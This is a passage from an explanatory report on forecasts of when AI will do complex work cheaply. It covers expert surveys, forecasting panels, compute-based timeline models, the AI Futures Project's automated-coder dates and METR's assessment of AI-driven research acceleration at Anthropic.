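Liability is a separate obstacle. A client can't sue an AI model for approving a bad legal opinion, as she could a law firm, so a person or company has to accept the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to do this by selling guaranteed results. The client would then pay a premium instead of checking the work herself, and the seller would decide how much checking is worthwhile.

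### What has to fall to reach 10% or 1%

The next table uses GDPval's averages to show how far checking times would have to fall to meet cost targets of $36 and $3.61 for a task worth $361. It assumes that computation is free and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Target | Strategy and success rate | Longest affordable check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retry, 85% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | Human fallback, 95% | 23 minutes |
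| 1% | Retry, 85% | 4 minutes |
| 1% | Human fallback, 99.5% | 2 minutes |

At GPT-5.5's success rate, meeting the 10% target requires cutting the measured checking time of 109 minutes to about a third, which seems achievable with better tools and practised reviewers. Meeting the 1% target requires cutting it to about four minutes, 28 times as fast. Few people could assess seven hours of professional work in that time, so reaching 1% almost certainly means that nobody looks at most of the results.

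A seller of guaranteed results could do this by checking a sample. If each check of the $600 job from the first example costs $75, checking one job in 20 adds $3.75 to the price of every job. If a bad result costs the seller $2,000 in compensation, the 10% target of $60 allows about one failure in 36 jobs. The 1% target of $6 leaves $2.25 per job for compensation, so no more than about one job in 900 can fail.

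The seller also has to know that the failure rate is that low. To be 95% confident, she needs about 2,700 checks in a row without a failure. These cost about $200,000 and may have to be repeated when the model changes. A company that handles a million insurance claims a year can spread that cost at 20 cents a claim, but a law firm that writes 50 unusual opinions a year can't, and it will never have enough cases to establish the rate.

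## What surveys of experts and forecasting platforms say

Benchmark scores, prices and review times are each evidence about one part of the claim that AI will solve complex problems at trivial cost. Survey respondents have to weigh all of this evidence, along with much that nobody has measured, and name a date. In recent surveys, their answers range from "it has already happened" to the end of the century, and much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded.

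### What counts as arrival

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines beat human workers on quality and cost at every task. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* instructs respondents to leave aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. Another question concerns the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

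In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, limits its definition of AGI to non-physical work. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Its computation may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

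Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two AGI questions, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in the maths section of a US college entrance exam and learn an old video game. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car.

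| Milestone | Tasks | Standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, including physical ones | Better than human workers | Below the human price |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below the human price |
| The Institute's AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Five times the human price |
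| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, all on a computer | Fixed scores | None |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Four tests, one of them physical | Fixed scores | None |

None of these definitions matches the economists' premise of trivial cost. On the $600 job from the first example, the yardsticks for trivial cost are $60 and $6, but HLMI could cost $599 and the Institute's AGI could cost $3,000. Neither Metaculus question limits what a system can cost.

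The cost limits probably matter less than they seem. If the price of a fixed capability keeps falling 5- to 13-fold a year, a system that starts at five times the human price will reach a trivial running cost at most a year later than one that starts at the human price.

The range of tasks a milestone covers can move its forecast date much further. A milestone that requires every task isn't reached until AI can do the last one. If a job has 100 tasks, and each has an independent 99% chance of being within a machine's reach by 2045, the chance that all of them will be is only 37%. A client who wants a contract or a valuation needs AI to do only that task, and doesn't have to wait for it to do the others or for robots that can fit a kitchen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least even odds that AI would be able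 to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Their even-odds date for HLMI was 2047.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

For the latest round of its survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

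AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent sees only a random selection of the questions. The timing questions come in two versions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents name the years by which they think the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they estimate the chance of HLMI within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Someone with a settled view should answer both versions consistently, but answers to the fixed-years version have generally implied later dates.

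AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every year, and averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, if a researcher gives only a 30% chance at the latest date she is asked about, the year in which her curve reaches 50% depends on the shape of curve the analyst chose.

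Averaging gives a lot of weight to people with extreme views. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The average is 33%, but the middle answer is 10%. At the early end of the 2023 forecast, the average chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10%. That would be the average if every researcher gave about 10%, but also if a tenth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible.

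The 2016 results show that the summary forecast can depend on which versions of the question are included. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 100 years until an even chance of full automation among people who named years for fixed probabilities. The published average, which combines both versions of the question, was about 120 years.

### Earlier dates in each round

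AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives, for each round, the year in which the average chance reached 50%.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Wait for HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
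| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved. (Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, which doesn't change the pattern.) It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also expanded its pool from two publication venues to six between those rounds, so a change in who answered could explain part of the jump. That change can't explain why the date moved another five years earlier in the latest round, which used the same six venues.

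The estimated date for full automation has also moved earlier, by 66 years since 2022, which is more than three times the shift in the HLMI date. But it was so distant in 2022 that it still falls at the end of the century.

### Why full automation comes 56 years later

In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers predicted that full automation of occupations would arrive 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. These forecasts are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts gave each question to a random part of the same sample, so differences in the kinds of expert who answered can't explain the gap.

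According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large but think differences in definition and wording may contribute. The questions differ in at least two ways besides their definitions. Before the HLMI question, respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the full automation question has no such instruction. Before the full automation question, respondents estimate dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest occupation to automate is likely to give a later date for all of them.

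"Task" may also make respondents think of something with a beginning, an end and perhaps a score, like the benchmarks AI researchers use at work, while "occupation" may make them think of a person who deals with clients, takes responsibility and notices what needs doing without being asked. Respondents may also be predicting when society would accept a machine judge or priest, even though they were told to consider only feasibility. AI Impacts could test these explanations by swapping the order of the questions or giving both to the same people.

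The HLMI wording is more relevant here because the forecast concerns complex problems rather than jobs. But the size of the gap between the two dates is a reason to distrust both. If a change of wording moves the answer by half a century, most respondents probably don't have a worked-out forecast and form one from whatever the question suggests.

A lower standard for AGI produces earlier forecasts. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. Two thirds of these researchers therefore expected AGI by 2031. With so few respondents, the share of all AI researchers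 who think AGI exists could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%, even if the sample were random. Respondents could also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, since "a wide range" could mean what current models already do.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Institute surveys a standing panel every month, which lets it follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

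Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

The median year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees in this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional median and the upper quartile, or about 2057. By the same reasoning, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 25% = 20%. These figures are approximate because the Institute took the median answer to each question separately, and those medians may not match any single expert's answers.

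HLMI should be harder to reach than the Institute's AGI because it includes physical work, requires all tasks rather than 90% of them, and sets a lower price. But the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave HLMI even odds by 2042, about 15 years before the panel's date for AGI, and they answered 16 months before the panel did. The Institute requires a commercial product and the agreement of a majority, which could delay its milestone by a few years. A footnote in its report also describes AGI as outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. If some panelists had that version in mind, their dates would be later. The rest of the difference must come from who answered and how the question was asked, and it is large compared with the differences that economists care about.

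The panel's answers about METR's time horizons are not very consistent either. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The median expert also gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the doubling time would have to lengthen to two and a half to three years.

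An abrupt slowdown in 2027 is possible, but METR's data showed no sign of one. Some panelists may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to show the result, or been thinking of tasks much longer than eight hours. The superforecasters' answers are easier to reconcile. They expected 3.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and eight-hour tasks by 2028.

Large economic effects could come before AGI. The average expert gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, including a 35% chance that it will matter more. The experts' near-term forecasts are modest. Portfolio reports that they expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. People still work the assisted hours, so even 18% is far from a world where solutions cost 1% of the human price.

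### What "23%" meant in the rapid scenario

The Institute also asked the panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The result was 23%. The Institute first presented this figure as the probability that experts gave the scenario. After readers criticized the wording in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Institute corrected both the post and the report.

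The two quantities can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, because people describe the same events differently. Another expert might also answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. Most forecasters probably fall somewhere in between, so the answer can't be converted into a probability without knowing how much disagreement they expected.

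The AGI question has a milder version of this problem. The 80% is a genuine probability, because a majority of the panel either agrees or doesn't. But it is the probability that panelists will agree, and they could take years to do so about a system that already meets the definition. In the Cybernews poll, more than a fifth of the researchers already think that AGI exists, and most of the others don't.

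### Forecasts that go out of date

The researchers in the 2024 round answered shortly before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% time horizon was one hour. By the time AI Impacts published their answers, 21 months later, METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure the best models. The 2042 median is the newest in the series, but it does not reflect these developments.

The Institute publishes faster, but a result from METR still made part of its survey out of date while panelists were answering. On 8 May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, close to what the experts expected for the end of the year. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week. If success falls with task length as it did for Mythos Preview, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven and a half hours, just under the level that the median expert had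 given a 50% chance of being reached by 2030. The comparison is only approximate because METR used a new set of tasks.

Newer evidence doesn't have to change a distant forecast much. Experts who put AGI in 2050 may think that current methods will master software quickly and then stall on work that nobody can score. If so, they already expected fast progress on METR's tasks and have no reason to revise their date. The panel's forecasts have moved a little. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

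### Who answers

Only 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, down from 15% in 2023. With a response rate this low, the views of those who didn't respond matter more than the size of the sample. If half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2042 but only 40% of the non-respondents do, the true share among everyone contacted is 41%.

AI Impacts tries to limit bias in who chooses to respond by paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts also checked whether people who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave different answers. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was the same as the median for all respondents, which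 is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce that result. The forecast dates could still be biased, because researchers who find AI exciting may be more likely to respond even if they aren't worried about the risks.

The known biases would shift the dates in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the dates too early. But people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected HLMI sooner, so their underrepresentation makes the dates too late.

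The AI Impacts sample also includes too few people from the companies that build frontier models, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. This probably makes the survey's forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in the summer of 2025 and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models and use agents all day, but they also often own shares in their employers and work among people who have bet their careers on fast progress, so a survey with more of them might not be more accurate.

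### Experts and trained forecasters

Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting social and technical change decades ahead. AI researchers rarely get feedback on long-range forecasts, and many have never had to express a belief as a probability. Superforecasters have had that practice, but their median year for AGI on the Institute's panel was only three years earlier than the experts'. Inexperience with forecasting therefore can't explain why the experts' date is so late.

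The agreement is weaker evidence for a date around 2050 than it looks. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they may rely on experts for technical subjects. Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't help much in choosing between long-term views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later.

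### What averaging can fix

The usual argument for pooling forecasts is that individual errors cancel out. If each of 1,580 researchers were typically wrong by 30 years, and their errors were independent, the average would be off by less than one year, so random error is a minor concern in a survey this large. The 56-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation comes from errors that respondents share, which surveying another 10,000 people would not reduce.

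Pooling forecasts can also hide disagreement. In 2025, the Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Someone who saw only the median might think most of the experts held roughly that view, when few did.

AI Impacts itself regards the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to consider them highly reliable. It defends them by arguing that governments and firms act on some view of the future whatever they do, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Surveys also draw on knowledge that trend lines leave out, such as a researcher's experience of watching AI agents fail at parts of her own work that no benchmark measures.

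Changes between rounds are more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical, so any constant bias cancels out. The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three later rounds. Forecasters who expect to name an earlier year next time should name it now, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that researchers react too slowly to progress. But with only three revisions, all would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. Still, anyone who uses the 2042 date today has some reason to lean earlier, because respondents gave it before they had seen an agent finish a day's work.

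## Models that calculate a date from computing power and automated research

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They separately estimate quantities such as how fast spending grows and how much computation an ability needs, then work out the date from those estimates. Readers can then see how the date depends on each estimate. The method still relies on judgement, because nobody has good data for several of the quantities.

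### How the calculation works

An AI company's spending buys computation, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. Forecasters call the product effective compute. It is the amount of computation a developer would have needed for the same result with the algorithms of some base year:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecaster then decides how much effective compute a milestone needs. Suppose it needs a million times as much as today's best model, and that each year spending grows 2.5-fold, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows about 11-fold a year, and the milestone is 5.7 years away. If spending stops growing and the other two rates hold, it is 9.2 years away.

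The computing requirement is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has built such a system. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report based its estimates on computation in nature. Its anchors, or reference points, ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra assigned probabilities to these and several anchors in between, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.

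That date also depended heavily on her assumption that algorithms improve by about 30% a year. A thousandfold improvement would take 26 years at that rate, but just over six at about 200% a year, which later research suggests is closer to the truth.

In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, AI automates part of the research before it can do all of it. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. The most important assumption is how much more effective compute AI needs for the hardest tasks than for the first 20%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years and a 100-fold increase takes two, not counting any speedup from AI's contribution to research.

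### When research can sustain itself

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a summary of a pilot study, reports that in some economic models of automated research, many years of progress happen in months. In such models, better AI makes research more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Let r be the number of times AI's research productivity doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If r is 0.5, the total must quadruple for productivity to double. If one unit of research has been done so far, the first doubling needs three more units and the second needs another 12. The second needs four times as much research as the first, but the AIs are twice as productive by then, so it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes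 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

When r is below 1, progress slows unless someone adds input. In the first row, the company could keep the second doubling to 12 months by doubling its chips. When r is above 1, progress accelerates even without more chips.

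Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. A company can still progress twice as fast with AI's help while r is below 1, but the speed-up would fade if its chips, staff and budget stopped growing.

### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The most detailed current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The scenario is named for the year in which its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought AI research was most likely to be automated. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, and other team members expected it even later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

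The group's later AI Futures Model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally speeds up its own improvement. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model dates this milestone by projecting effective compute and estimating how METR's time horizon grows with it. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculates when effective compute will be large enough to reach it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling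 time from 5.5 months to four.

A rough calculation shows that Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 depends on the horizon's doubling time getting shorter. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in spring 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings, or 37 months at four months each, which would be mid-2029. Keeping the three-year requirement would add only half a year. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the 9.4 doublings would take 25 months, which leads to mid-2028. At that rate of shortening, the horizon would also become infinite after 40 months.

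Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will shorten, and METR's data can't yet resolve the disagreement.

### The August forecast and coding uplift

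In August the group therefore added two other ways of estimating the effective compute an automated coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

t = d × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(current uplift − 1))

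Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time d of five months and a target uplift of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.25 doublings, which gives a date of May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 1.04, his approximate lower bound from METR's trial | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
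| Doubling time 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Target uplift 32 | September 2028 |

The uncertain target affects these models less than it affects forecasts based on time horizons. The current uplift from AI matters most, and measurements of it differ. METR considers its own trial's figure too low, while Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and cited previous research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

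Lifland and colleagues reply, correctly, that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. A constant bias would still make the date too early, because the calculation would start from too high an uplift.

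The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

The table gives the authors' medians for the automated coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
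| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April change besides the shorter requirement. METR's revised task suite showed faster growth, newly tested models continued the trend, and coding agents had become much more popular. In August they described the change as slight and said better methods had made them somewhat more confident. The uncertainty around the medians is large. Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after October 2070.

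### METR's study of Anthropic

Much of the argument about feedback had rested on surveys and on what AI companies chose to publish. METR's staff then examined Anthropic's research from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

According to thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents, and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

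In METR's main measurement, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to the news site Infobae. Based on all the evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

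The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the noise within one method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says the factor may fall because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

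If Anthropic started unusually far behind, as Naam suspects, part of its acceleration is catching up, and a forecast for the whole field should use something closer to 1.4. Anthropic's record may be the better guide, however, if other companies' scores are inflated. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate may be too high, and also warns that the index concentrates on easy-to-verify tasks. But the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended.

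METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The figure is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't accelerate by increasing its training computation faster than before.

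According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't carry over fully to the company. Even if the 12-fold gain were real, overall progress might only about double in speed. Suppose progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computation for experiments, so that 12 times the work makes it √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. If algorithms account for half of overall progress and the other half doesn't change, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast.

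Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both reasons are plausible, but METR says readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

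A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The reviewers also thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

### Does spending explain the acceleration?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

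This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about training computation. A company can also spend more on staff, experiments and expert-written practice problems, which aren't part of the final training run. METR had reasoned beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably. Imas and Garicano's result would explain how that acceleration happened.

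The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of coding agents, an economist can correctly count the bill as extra spending, and METR can correctly count the agents' work as AI's contribution. To separate the two, we would need to know how much Anthropic would have gained by spending the same money on people or chips instead, and the figures needed for that are not public.

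If a rising budget drives the acceleration, it should fade when the budget can no longer grow as fast, but if each model makes the next one easier to build, the acceleration could continue on a budget that grows at a steady rate. METR's study shows fairly convincingly that Anthropic has sped up and that AI helped. It is much weaker evidence that the company could keep speeding up without ever-larger inputs.

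### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

The superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone than the automated coder, and neither can do all professional work.

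| Milestone | What AI has to be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Be worth more to an AI company's coding than all its human engineers | Medians of November 2027 to January 2030 (August) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do AI research alone, better than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 (November) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (November) |

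The new dates depend mainly on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI currently speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They stress that this speedup requires far more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the assumptions used above for the staff polls, employees would have to be almost six times as productive.

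In their August model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. They therefore tried several simpler methods and also filtered the August model's simulated futures, keeping only those that match METR's estimate.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
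| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filtered date is only three months after publication, which is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. McCandlish cites that conclusion in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The filtered date is later when the authors also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

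Filtering also assumes that METR's estimate of 1.7 is correct, but it may be wrong. Suppose a reader fully trusted the August model and so started with a 4% probability that the speed-up is real. Suppose also that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should put the probability at 0.04 × 0.8/(0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15), or about 18%. This isn't the right probability for the model's creators, who have other reasons to think their old model was too slow. But the example shows why a forecaster shouldn't update fully on one surprising measurement.

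If METR's factor of 1.4 is the better estimate and AI's share is still 80%, the speed-up from AI is only 1.3-fold. The simpler methods don't all depend on METR's estimate, but most draw on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is little evidence of whether other companies are progressing as fast. Davidson's model also assumes that software improvements alone can sustain the loop, which Cunningham and colleagues think isn't happening yet.

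Other forecasters agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's internal records, which show an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in October, are also hard to reconcile with a 2027 date. The records are stronger evidence against full automation in early 2027 than against continued acceleration, because AI can speed up research without doing it alone.

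Politics could delay the milestones too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A coordinated slowdown would violate the forecast's condition, so the resulting delay would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Chips, experiments and data

METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. The 12 months cover most of 2027, but if the November forecast is too early, the period that matters falls after them.

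Computing power could become the tightest limit after that, because Anthropic's spending on it has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. A forecaster who extends that growth into the 2030s assumes that chip production will speed up or that better algorithms will make up the difference.

Experiments also take time. If thinking and coding take 60% of a research project and waiting for training runs takes 40%, infinitely fast AI researchers would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Better researchers can reduce the waiting by choosing more informative experiments or testing ideas on smaller models, and more efficient algorithms let them run more tests on the same chips. It is uncertain how much waiting this can remove, because some methods work on small models and fail only at full scale. In August the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model so that an improvement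 takes effect only once a company has trained an AI model with it, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

Data is less of a problem for coding and mathematics than for work that a program can't score. Automated researchers could write more practice problems and better scoring programs, but they can't make a court decide a contract dispute sooner. A loop of automated research that works well on benchmarks could therefore do much less for the professions.

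### From AI research to other professions

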